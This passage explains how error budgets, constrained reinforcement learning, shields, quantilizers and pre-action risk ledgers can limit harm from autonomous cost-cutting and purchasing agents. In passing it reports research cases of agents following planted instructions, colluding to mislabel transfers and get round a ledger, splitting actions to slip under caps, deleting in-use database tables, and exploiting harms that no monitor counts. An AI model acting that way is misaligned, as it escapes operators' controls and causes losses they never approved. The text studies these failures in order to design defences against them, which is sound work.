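Another family of algorithms restricts how far the policy can move at each update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts from the problem that an algorithm can't know a new policy's exact cost before trying it. The algorithm has data only from the current policy, and those data give good estimates only for policies that behave almost the same way.

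Constrained policy optimization (CPO) therefore repeats the following calculation. It runs the current policy π_k, records the rewards and costs, and estimates how each possible change would affect both. It then looks for the new policy π that

- maximizes the estimated gain in reward
- satisfies J_c(π_k) + estimated change in cost ≤ d
- satisfies D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

D measures the average difference between the two policies' choices, and δ sets the size of the "trust region" within which the estimates are usable. Solving this problem exactly is too slow for a large neural network, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer algorithm, the update follows the boundary of the cost limit if the most rewarding step would cross it. A final check shortens the step if the approximations are too optimistic.

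Achiam and colleagues prove that, for the update before these approximations, the new policy's expected cost can exceed d by at most

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest effect, in any state, that letting the new policy choose the next action would have on expected future cost. The guarantee applies throughout training, which the Lagrangian method can't offer, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so even ε = 0.1 gives a bound that rules nothing out. CPO's real protection comes from taking small steps and measuring the cost after each one.

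Neither family is safe to run on a live service from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. The underlying reason, according to *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022), is that an agent with no prior knowledge of what is unsafe has to learn by doing unsafe things, so it can satisfy a budget only in the long run. A company would have to train the cost-cutting agent in a simulator or from old records, or set aside part of the real budget for training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes automatically adjusting the budget during training to reduce such violations.

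### Showing the agent its remaining budget

A CMDP limits expected cost. The cost-cutting agent can meet its limit by choosing at random each morning whether to run lean, with probability 11/28. Its expected number of errors is then exactly 1,000. But the number of lean days varies, and in about 42% of windows the agent runs lean 12 times or more and misses the service's objective, even though it satisfies the CMDP.

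Averages can also hide trade-offs between services. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy trained under one pooled constraint can exceed tight budgets and offset this by staying under generous ones. The same can happen with equal budgets. For instance, the company might train one agent for two services like the example, except that a lean day saves $500 on one and $400 on the other. If the limit is an average of 1,000 errors per service, the most profitable plan is to run the first service lean for 22 days and the second not at all. This saves $11,000, compared with $9,900 if each service keeps to its own budget, but the first service's users get 1,440 errors.

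An error budget responds to what has already happened in the current window, and several methods give a learning agent the same information by adding a budget to the state. Boutilier and Lu introduced the budgeted Markov decision process in 2016. Its policy takes the budget as an input, so operators can change the limit after training, as product managers change an SLO. Carrara and colleagues extended the method to problems with continuous states and unknown behaviour. Their policy chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. If one action would use too little of the budget and another too much, the policy chooses between them at random. For a single morning with a budget of 35.7 errors, it would run lean with probability (35.7 − 20)/(60 − 20), or about 11/28. This budget still limits expected future errors, so the same run of bad luck is possible.

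Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, track the costs that actually occur. Their agent sees z, the fraction of its budget that remains. Without discounting, z starts at 1 and changes after each step by

z ← z − c/d

While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z falls below zero, it receives a penalty at every step, which is infinite in theory and a large number in practice. With an infinite penalty, a policy must stay within budget with probability one, not just on average, to avoid an infinite expected loss. The constraint is now part of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can train the agent.

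This lets the agent plan ahead, which the on/off freeze did not. On the first morning, a lean day would leave 940 errors for the other 27 days, which need at least 540, so the agent can run lean. After 11 lean days it has 340 errors left for 17 days, exactly enough for normal running, so it stops running lean. With a rolling window, the agent must also know how many errors will drop out of the window each day.

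*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a similar calculation when the agent chooses actions. The method tracks the remaining budget and removes any action whose expected cost is too large for it. In some states, this leaves the agent with no permissible action.

Sauté RL has a related weakness. A server failure like the one in Google's example, which used 65% of the budget, would add 650 errors to the 560 from normal running, so even an agent that never ran lean would exceed 1,000. No policy could stay within budget with probability one. Once z is below zero, the penalty is the same whatever the agent does. If errors can't be undone, the agent has no reason to avoid more of them for the rest of the window. A human team would be under a freeze during that time, but an operator would need to add one separately for the agent.

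A penalty that grows with the overspend avoids this. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) also adds past violations to the state, but its penalty for a further violation rises gradually from zero to a fixed maximum. Suppose the maximum is $20 per error and applies once the service is 100 errors over budget. A twelfth lean day would then save $400 for a penalty of $160, so the agent would take it. A thirteenth would add $480 to the penalty, more than it would save, so the agent would stop 40 errors over the limit. The agent always has a reason to limit the overspend, but it still plans a small one. The guarantee applies over the long run, where total violations grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero.

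*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) deals with budgets that change from one task to the next, as when advertisers each set their own. The system learns from records of past operation. It models which sequences of events are plausible, rules out those that exceed the current budget, and favours the most rewarding of the rest. In theory, each run stays within its budget. However, the records must contain enough runs that stayed within budget, which would be a problem for a service that has always missed its objective.

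The approach now extends to agents built on large language models. Lamb and colleagues tell such agents their total and remaining budget in ordinary words at every turn. They trained models on coding tasks and a simple grid game, with budgets for generated text, calls to other programs, or steps, and compared eleven training objectives. One objective uses a separate learned penalty for each budget size, which rises the more often the agent exceeds that budget. The penalty is capped so that an agent that succeeds over budget never scores worse than one that fails within it. That priority is reasonable if exceeding the budget means a larger computing bill, but it would be wrong for an error budget, where a missed saving matters less than a broken service. These agents also control their own usage directly and receive an exact count of it, whereas the effect of running a service on fewer resources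 depends on traffic and hardware.

### Error budgets and constrained learning compared

| | Error budget | CMDP with a learned price | Sauté RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Share of events that may fail in a window | Expected total cost | Actual total cost in each run |
| Measurement | Monitor on the live service | Cost signal during training | Cost signal in training and in use |
| Price of an error | None until the budget is gone | λ for every error | None until the budget is gone, then a huge penalty |
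| Response to overspending | People halt risky changes | Training raises λ | No further incentive |
| What the limit covers | The window that actually happens | Average over many runs | Every run, if a suitable policy exists |

An error budget is a share of requests, so it grows with traffic, while the limit d is usually a fixed number. A company could account for this by assigning a cost of 0.999 to each failed request and −0.001 to each successful one, and setting d to zero. This works for an average limit, but Sauté RL assumes that costs are never negative, so it would need some other adjustment. Discounting also fits an error budget poorly. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.99, an error on the last day of the window counts only 0.76 times as much as one on the first day, though users notice both equally. Yu, Bae and Lee note that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding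 limit on the long-run average. An operator who wants a trained agent to respect an SLO should therefore use undiscounted costs.

**Measurement.** Both traditions need a trustworthy count of failures. CMDP research generally takes the cost signal as given, but that signal has to cover everything the company cares about. If it counts only failed requests, no value of λ will discourage the agent from deleting old backups. Training makes the omission more serious, because an agent penalized only for failed requests learns to look for gains in actions whose harms aren't counted.

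A CMDP gives product managers λ, the savings lost for each error avoided, which an ordinary error budget doesn't provide. If λ is $10, tightening the objective from 1,000 errors to 900 would cost about $1,000 in lost savings every four weeks. Managers can compare that cost with what 100 fewer errors are worth to users.

**Response to overspending.** A freeze works whatever the agent has learned, provided somebody can enforce it. A higher λ works only by changing the agent's behaviour, so it does nothing if training has ended and λ no longer updates. Suppose that after the company has trained its agent, a fault elsewhere adds 10 errors a day. Normal running now produces 840 errors, which leaves room in the budget for only four lean days. An agent that has learned to run lean 11 times produces 1,280 errors. One that tracks its remaining budget, but still expects 20 errors on a normal day, stops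 after nine lean days and produces 1,200. The on/off freeze would produce the most errors, 1,440, if the agent ran lean until the freeze took effect. Training the limit into an agent can therefore reduce overspending even when conditions change, but the mathematical guarantee no longer holds.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual CMDP methods bound expected cumulative cost. The limit therefore applies to the average over many runs, not to each run. This suits a company that runs thousands of small, similar services and cares about the total, but it suits a single important service much less well. If that service produces 1,680 errors in four weeks, an average of 1,000 over many such periods doesn't help the users who had those errors.

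## The case for charging each action before it is taken

An error budget counts a failed request only after a user has suffered it, and a learned penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit. Operators can accept that delay when each failure is small and they can still prevent the next one, but it is harder to accept when an agent pays an invoice, deletes a database or sends a confidential file to the wrong person. One such action can do more harm than the whole budget allows, and nobody can undo it. Some researchers therefore want to charge each action to the budget before the agent takes it, and to refuse the action if too little of the budget remains.

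Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put the argument in mathematical form. In their model, irreversible events happen at random at an average rate Λ, and each is over in an instant. The chance of at least one in a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If there is one event every 100 days on average, the chance of at least one in 28 days is 24%. Adding monitors or making them respond faster doesn't change that chance. This follows almost directly from the assumption that a monitor detects an event only once it is over, and it stops being true if the action takes time or has to pass a checkpoint first. Trading firms use such a checkpoint, a gateway that rejects any order above a fixed size before the exchange can fill it.

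But a cap on each order doesn't cap the total.

### An account for irreversible harm

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate losing $250,000 in a trading day, after whatever it can recover through refunds and cancellations. When a supplier's price starts to rise, all 50 agents decide to buy at once. Every order is within its agent's limit, but together they could commit the company to $2.5 million of spending that nobody approved.

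Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, who work at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, propose a shared ledger run by software outside the agents. It works as follows:

1. An agent proposes an action, and the software looks up the charge for it.
2. The software checks three accounts: the agent's own, that of the workflow it belongs to, and that of the tenant, which here is the company. If the charge would take any of them over budget, the software refuses the action.
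3. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three accounts, and the agent may act.
4. If the action goes ahead, the software confirms the reservation. If the agent cancels, or the company gets its money back, the software releases it.

Checking and reserving happen as one indivisible operation, so two agents can't both spend the last $20,000.

The charge is a quantile of the residual loss, meaning the loss that remains after every attempt at recovery:

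c_γ(e) = the γ-quantile of the residual loss from action e

With γ set at 0.95, the loss exceeds the charge one time in 20. In finance, a charge set this way is called value at risk. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so the average loss is 25%. But recovery varies, and the 95th percentile of the loss is 52%, so a $50,000 order uses $26,000 of the budget. The company's account has room for nine such orders, and the software blocks the tenth.

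The charge has to come from outside the agent, because an agent under an attacker's control could describe a nonrefundable payment as refundable and get a lower charge. The software identifies the action for itself, using the tool the agent is calling and the exact request, and later checks the receipt. If it can't identify the action, it applies the highest charge for any type the action might be. The company still has to trust whoever sets the charge for each type.

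The same ledger could control the cost-cutting agent. It would charge each lean day's 40 extra errors in advance against the 440 that normal running leaves, so it would allow 11 lean days and block the twelfth without relying on a careful approver. The number of extra errors would vary from day to day, so the ledger could charge the 95th percentile instead of the average. If that were 55, it would stop the agent after eight lean days. At an average of 40 a day, those days would produce about 320 extra errors and leave about 120 of the budget unused.

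*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already used the name "irreversibility budget" for a simpler scheme for military agents. Every tool call adds a score between 0 and 1, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorizes it to continue. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5 each but share a collective budget of 25, so they can't all use their full allowance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think adding up scores suits a few closely supervised agents. In a large fleet, agents can split or mislabel their actions, and one event can make many actions go wrong together.

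### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the purchasing agents 300 times. The median order was about $15,000. With their settings, the 50 agents would propose about 24 orders in normal conditions and another 125 during a price spike lasting 50 of the 1,000 time steps. Two per-action checks always applied, the $50,000 cap and a limit on how often each agent could order. The researchers then compared different ways of controlling the total.

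| Control, with 50 agents | Loss as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Per-action checks only | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker, losses visible after 50 steps | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker, losses visible at once | 1.03 |
| Shared ledger | 0.48 |

Every run with only per-action checks exceeded the tolerance, but no run with the ledger did. The gap widened as the fleet grew. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the tolerance under per-action checks and stayed near 0.48 times with the ledger.

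These figures are mostly arithmetic. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the fleet grew, so 20 times as many agents lost 20 times as much. The 0.48 is the average loss on an order (25% of its value) divided by the 52% charge. A shared limit works if the charges are correct, but the main simulation assumed they were correct.

The circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance, most resembles an error budget with an on/off freeze. When losses were visible immediately, it arguably did better than the ledger. It exceeded the tolerance by only 3%, and since losses are proportional to purchases on average, it let the company buy roughly twice as much as the ledger did. When losses took 50 steps to appear, the spike was over before the breaker could respond, and the result was nearly as bad as having no shared control.

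The case for reserving budget in advance is therefore strongest when harm is slow to appear. Failed requests show up on a monitor within minutes, so a freeze may be enough for them. But a freeze won't prevent the loss of backups if nobody discovers for months that they were deleted. Fast detection also helps only when the loss each action can cause is small compared with the tolerance. If the tolerance is $250,000 and one order can lose $500,000, the company could lose twice its tolerance before the breaker trips.

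The ledger also made splitting large actions less useful for agents. When attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into payments below the cap, the per-action checks let all of it through. The ledger let through $459,000, however small the payments were, because it charges for the amount at risk instead of counting payments. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the total to $200,000.

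### When the charges are wrong

A ledger limits the sum of its charges, but actual losses can be higher. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) state in *CASEL*, a study of a similar ledger for single agents, that expected harm from the admitted actions stays within the budget if each action is charged at least its expected harm. Even well-calibrated estimates do not meet this condition, because they are too low for some actions and too high for others.

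When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance, and nothing in the accounts showed a problem. Charging four times too much was safe, but the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. The researchers prefer overcharging to undercharging because operators will notice that work has stopped.

Mislabelled actions did more damage. When colluding agents falsely labelled final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. The rule that the software must identify each action itself is meant to prevent this, but it depends on an accurate registry of tools and action types.

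The ledger also failed when one event made many losses worse, as when the price spike that prompts everyone to buy also makes suppliers refuse refunds. In the simulation, average recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the spike, so each order lost 75% of its value on average while the ledger still charged 52%. This put 59% of runs over the tolerance. Raising the charges during the spike helped only if the software detected the spike almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of ten, detection made no difference. So the ledger, like the circuit breaker, can fail when information arrives late, though it depends on timely information about prices rather than losses.

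There is some evidence that agents act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of agents working on two public benchmarks. In one, agents with different jobs came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action. Nagaraj and Lee expect this from agents built on one underlying model, because they share its faults, and adding more of them doesn't spread the risk. The failures in the simulation happened because losses also became harder to recover, and neither work measures how often that happens when agents act together.

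### Work that the ledger turns away

A ledger can keep losses within the limit and still block routine work. With a budget equal to the tolerance, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's agents could place every routine order before the price spike but only 14% of the orders during it. That used up the budget, so routine work had to wait for the next window. A larger budget allows more orders but weakens the protection. When the budget was twice the tolerance, up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

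Other remedies have smaller drawbacks. When one rogue workflow used up the shared budget, a well-behaved workflow's throughput fell to 48%, and capping each workflow at 60% of the budget raised it to 89%. Letting an approver authorize up to 50 extra actions per window restored 93% of the work after the spike. This added $75,000 of risk, which the ledger recorded separately as approved. However, an approver who agrees to everything would defeat the limit, as in the tiered policy.

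Patient attackers could also wait for the budget to refill. By spreading a campaign over three windows, they got 72% of it through.

Zhang and colleagues found a less obvious drawback of setting a risk budget for a whole task. Their system estimates the risk of each tool call and decides whether to run it, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. In a simulation of 20-step tasks, 7.02% of tasks included a seriously harmful error. When the researchers added a budget for the whole task while using the same amount of computation for checks, the figure rose to 11.82%. The budget tended to run out late in a task, after which the system used its checks on actions that were unlikely to do much harm.

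The version with a budget also sent 4.3% of actions to people for approval instead of 8.7%, so reduced human attention may account for some of the extra harm. And the researchers assumed how effective each kind of check would be. Still, the result shows a weakness in running totals. The action that exhausts a budget may be one of the safest in the task, and stopping it does nothing about the dangerous action that used up most of the budget ten steps earlier. An operator who can make only a limited number of checks should probably choose them by the risk of each action and keep the total as a backstop.

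### Pricing an action as an insurer would

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, takes the method of pricing from insurance. Each action that affects the outside world carries a toll:

toll = ρ(loss if the agent takes the action) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

Here ρ is a measure of risk that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The safe default is a version of the same action that commits to less. For example, the agent records a proposal to delete a table instead of deleting it, or drafts a large refund for a person to approve instead of paying it. The contract fixes the default for each type of action in advance. Otherwise, the operator could choose whichever default made the toll lowest, as Chen explains in a companion theory paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

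Before each action, the software quotes a reserve, which is the estimated toll plus a safety margin. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a permit. The agent can then act, provided nothing relevant has changed since the quote. If the reserve doesn't fit, the agent gets the safe default or a person decides. The software never returns the reserve, even when the action turns out to be harmless, so the budget runs out sooner than actual losses would require.

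In exchange, Chen offers a stronger guarantee than a series of 95th-percentile charges. With a chosen probability, say 95%, cumulative losses stay within cumulative reserves throughout the run. The method divides the remaining 5% among all the actions. Over 28 actions, each reserve can have at most a 0.18% chance of being too small, so the reserves must be large. The guarantee covers the amount of risk the agent takes on, and Chen doesn't claim that tolls improve its behaviour overall. An agent without enough budget for one action might take a worse one elsewhere.

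Charging each action before it is taken works even if the agent ignores the charge, because the software blocks any action the budget can't cover. A Lagrange multiplier also penalizes harm, but it works only if the agent takes the penalty into account.

Chen's experiments show that the size of the budget matters. In a simulated refund service, average losses were $302 with no limit. A budget of 400 units cut the average loss to $52 while allowing 63% of the authority the agent requested, weighted by action type and size. At 1,000 units, the agent could take every action it requested, and losses were the same as without a budget.

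The budget's effect was more abrupt in the database experiment. Chen replayed 360 recorded sequences of actions proposed by three language models. With a budget of 6,250 units, no sequence deleted a table. With 6,500, 53% did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. Without a limit, the average had been between about $990 and $1,230, depending on the model. In a live version with a real database, a budget of 500 prevented every loss in 30 runs. With 6,500, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five of their attempts, and the third did so in two of five. Deleting the table used about 6,360 units, so only the 6,500-unit budget allowed it.

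Splitting was a problem here as well. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocked it. But ten $50 coupons each counted as too small to price, and the agent could issue all ten for nothing. Chen's remedy is to price the running total E for each customer:

Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(0, E − 50)

The software now charges each coupon for the increase in Φ that it causes, and the charges for ten coupons total 675, the same as for the single refund. With this rule alone, the agent could still issue seven coupons before the budget ran out, so the software must also calculate the charge for the whole set before allowing any of it. This works only if the software can tell that the coupons belong together. Chen acknowledges in the theory paper that an agent could still avoid the toll by dividing an action among different sessions, related companies or other agents, unless the contract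 counts them as one.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices a whole session instead of each action. The premium depends on the expected loss, the largest single exposure and a risk score that combines the average risk of the actions with the risk of the worst ones, so one dangerous action can dominate the score. A company could use such a premium to judge whether an agent is worth running, but it would need a separate control to stop the dangerous action.

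### A simpler count, tested on working agents

Most of these schemes need an estimate of the loss from each action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting. Its software checks each tool call before it runs and keeps running totals of calls, calls that change something, and text processed. It sets the threshold for each total at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs on similar tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. Together the restarts keep the service down, and a running total can catch this even though a check on each restart would permit it.

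On the hardest of four security benchmarks, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% without making the agents less useful. Running totals don't account for all of the reduction, because the system also enforces fixed rules, such as which address an email may go to. When an agent reaches a threshold, the software asks it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. This is a reasonable way to interrupt an agent that an attacker has misled, but an agent determined to continue could do so.

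### What a reserve cannot restore

Nagaraj and Lee object to the insurance analogy itself. A bank can hold capital against bad loans because both are measured in money, and a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. No reserve can make a leaked file secret again. There is also no obvious exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a dollar and a breach of the law, so a single budget for all three relies on an unstated judgement about their relative value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept the second point and suggest that companies may need separate budgets for different kinds of harm.

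The objection is decisive if the reserve is supposed to compensate someone. It matters less if the budget only rations risky actions, because a company can sensibly limit how many irreversible purchases its agents make in a day even though it can't reverse them. But a ration still assigns each action a finite charge, so any action becomes available once the budget is large enough, as deleting the tables did at 6,500 units. Nagaraj and Lee recommend taking away the agent's ability to cause harm that a company would never knowingly accept.

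## The case for limits that are not budgets

Some of Google's own reliability engineers also think a company should never accept certain harms, however much it might save. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well when most of the company's products were simple web services. Its products can now lose data, expose private information or break regulations. Falzone and Treynor Sloss want "error budgets of zero" for such failures, because making them rare and repairing them quickly isn't good enough. Treynor Sloss founded site reliability engineering at Google and helped to create the method he is criticizing.

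With a budget of zero, a freeze always comes too late, because the first failure is already the loss the company wanted to prevent. Ruling out a harm requires controlling something that happens before it.

### Watching for hazards instead of failures

Google has borrowed its approach from safety engineering. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as a loss of control over a whole system instead of a chain of broken parts. A system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. A Google talk, *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), therefore separates safety, which means the absence of losses, from reliability, which means meeting requirements over time and is what an SLO measures.

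Google's textbook, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), now has a chapter on this approach. It covers what happens when a major outage occurs although no component has failed. The chapter begins with a day in 2019 when people who searched Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. The engineers wrote a very good postmortem, but they couldn't start it until after users had suffered the outage.

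System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the part of STAMP used to analyze a system before losses occur. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which each controller acts on some process and receives feedback about it. For every action a controller can take, they ask when it would be unsafe and how that situation could arise.

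Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four kinds of unsafe control action. The cost-cutting agent could commit all of them:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller fails to take a necessary action | The agent leaves spare servers off before a big sale |
| It takes an incorrect or inadequate action | It removes servers that the service needs |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It shuts down a server before moving its traffic elsewhere |
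| It stops an action too soon or continues it too long | It keeps running lean after traffic has risen |

These actions may not make any request fail immediately. Google engineers told a USENIX conference (2025) that "hazard states give you time." For example, a service with too few servers works until its traffic rises, which may take weeks, and engineers can find and correct the problem in that time.

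### The quota rightsizer

Google's most detailed example involves an automated optimizer with a secondary objective. The company gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources. To avoid waste, a program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and reduces the quota if the service consistently uses less than its quota.

In 2021 the rightsizer received false data showing that a critical service in Google's infrastructure used far fewer resources than it really did, so it calculated a new quota well below the service's needs. The system held the reduction for several weeks to give people time to object, but it never told anyone that the reduction was coming. The new quota then took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes an outage that matches this one, without naming the program. In that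 account, the delay was 30 days and indicators did show the pending action, but no engineer was monitoring them.

The rightsizer worked as designed. Engineers had taken a lot of care over the calculation that turns usage into a quota, but they understood the usage figure itself less well, even though it came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic. STPA covers both by considering four ways a quota could end up too small: the rightsizer behaves incorrectly, it gets incorrect feedback or none, its commands don't arrive, or the quota system mishandles them. The usage figure falls under the second because it is the rightsizer's feedback.

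According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, engineers solved the problem by finding ways to improve the feedback, not by giving the rightsizer a different SLO and error budget. This meant redesigning parts of Google's systems that had seemed unrelated. A budget would not have helped. The reduction caused no errors while it was pending, so a policy that ties autonomy to the remaining budget would not have restricted the rightsizer. The rightsizer would also have met an SLO for correct calculations, because its calculations were correct for the data it had. A ledger that deducted an amount from the budget for each reduction in advance would probably have relied on the same data and deducted very little.

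A strict rule could have failed for the same reason. Even with the obvious rule, that the rightsizer must never reduce a quota below what the service is using, a check against the reported usage would have approved the reduction.

Google had a similar outage in December 2020, when it could not verify users' requests. According to Google's explanation, reported by SecurityWeek, remnants of an old quota system recorded the usage of its User ID Service as zero. After a grace period, automated systems cut the service's quota. Google already had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover the case of zero reported load for a single service. The two outages are strong evidence that optimizers need better feedback, but much weaker evidence that fixed rules work better than budgets.

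### Blocking unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning has its own version of a fixed rule, called a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place this program between a learning agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Otherwise it does not interfere.

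In one of their examples, an agent learns to run a 100-litre hot water tank on as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to one litre a second, and flows in at one to two litres a second while a valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. Opening it could add six litres before the agent can close it, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

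Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to calculate such a shield by treating the environment as an opponent:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Add every state from which the opponent can force the system into a dangerous state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no more states to add.
4. Allow only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

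An agent that starts in a safe state will then never reach an unsafe one, even if it has learned nothing. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent's goal or on how likely any event is, but it requires a model that includes everything the environment might do that is relevant to safety.

Suppose that new servers take five minutes to start, and that a shield's model assumes demand for the example service never rises by more than 40 requests a second in any minute. The shield would stop the cost-cutting agent from cutting spare capacity below 200 requests a second. If the agent keeps only that minimum and a news story makes demand rise by 100 requests a second every minute, the service will be 300 requests a second short by the time new servers are ready. The shield will have enforced its limit correctly, but the limit was too low because the model underestimated how fast demand could rise.

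The shield also has to stay in place after training. If it replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the agent for such proposals, but note that its final policy may still include unsafe actions.

A per-step constraint applies to the cost of each move. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, require that at every step

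c(s, a, s′) ≤ c̄

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and c̄ is the maximum cost allowed for any one step. In a CMDP, low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one, but here they can't.

In this method, the agent starts without knowing the cost of most actions or the probabilities of their results, and learns both as it works. But it needs an initial safe policy whose cost at each step is known. It also needs a list of every state that could follow each action, and the method assumes that costs are a linear function of known features. The agent then works backwards from the last step, much as a shield does, and considers only actions whose possible results all leave it a safe way to continue.

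Shi and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − p, the agent stays within the limit at every step of every run. The operator can make p small but not zero, so even this "hard" constraint leaves some chance of a violation. They also prove that any safe algorithm must give up some reward while it learns. The minimum loss can grow with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin can quadruple the loss. This margin is roughly how far the initial policy stays below the limit. A company whose only trusted policy is barely safe could therefore lose a lot of reward while the agent learns a better one.

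### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

A shield can block only the harms that somebody has specified. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't require a list of harms. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. An agent that searches for the best plan may find one that works only because of a harm nobody specified. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, settles for a good plan instead of searching for the best one.

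The operator starts with a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as human engineers. The agent ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and chooses at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth of what engineers would do, choosing each action in proportion to how often engineers would take it.

The quantilizer discards the lowest-ranked actions, which have a total probability of 1 − q, and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability. If Q is the resulting distribution, then no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was before:

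Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The derivation does not depend on the value of c, so the bound holds even for costs that nobody measures or has thought of. If engineers would never take an action a, D(a) is zero, so the quantilizer will never take it either.

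Such limits lower performance. Suppose engineers' cost-cutting measures each save between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. One measure in 10,000 also destroys something valuable that no monitor covers, such as the only copy of a backup, at a cost of $50,000. The average hidden loss is $5 per measure.

| How the agent chooses | Average saving | Expected hidden loss, at most | Guaranteed net saving |
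|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the engineers (q = 1) | $500 | $5 | $495 |
| q = 0.5 | $750 | $10 | $740 |
| q = 0.1 | $950 | $50 | $900 |
| q = 0.01 | $995 | $500 | $495 |
| Always takes the best measure | $1,000 | $50,000 | −$49,000 |

The last row applies if the measure with the highest saving is also destructive, which is plausible because deleting things saves money. A 0.1-quantilizer gives up only $50 of the average saving to avoid that risk. It also rules out any measure engineers would never have tried, including good ones.

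In this example 0.1 happens to be the best q, but an operator can work that out only by knowing that the average hidden loss is $5. If it were $50, the best q would be about 0.3. The bound holds whether or not anyone knows the hidden loss, but the operator has to guess the loss to choose a sensible q.

Repeated decisions are a more serious problem. Suppose that each morning engineers are equally likely to remove a backup server or leave it running, and that the service fails only if somebody removes one on all 28 days. The engineers would cause that failure in about one of every 268 million 28-day windows. A 0.5-quantilizer that decides afresh each morning would always choose the cheaper half of the options, which is to remove a server, so it would cause the failure in every window. If harms added up from day to day, its expected harm would still be at most twice the engineers', but here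 the harm comes from the combination of removals. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it relies on a cost-independence assumption that appears to exclude such combinations.

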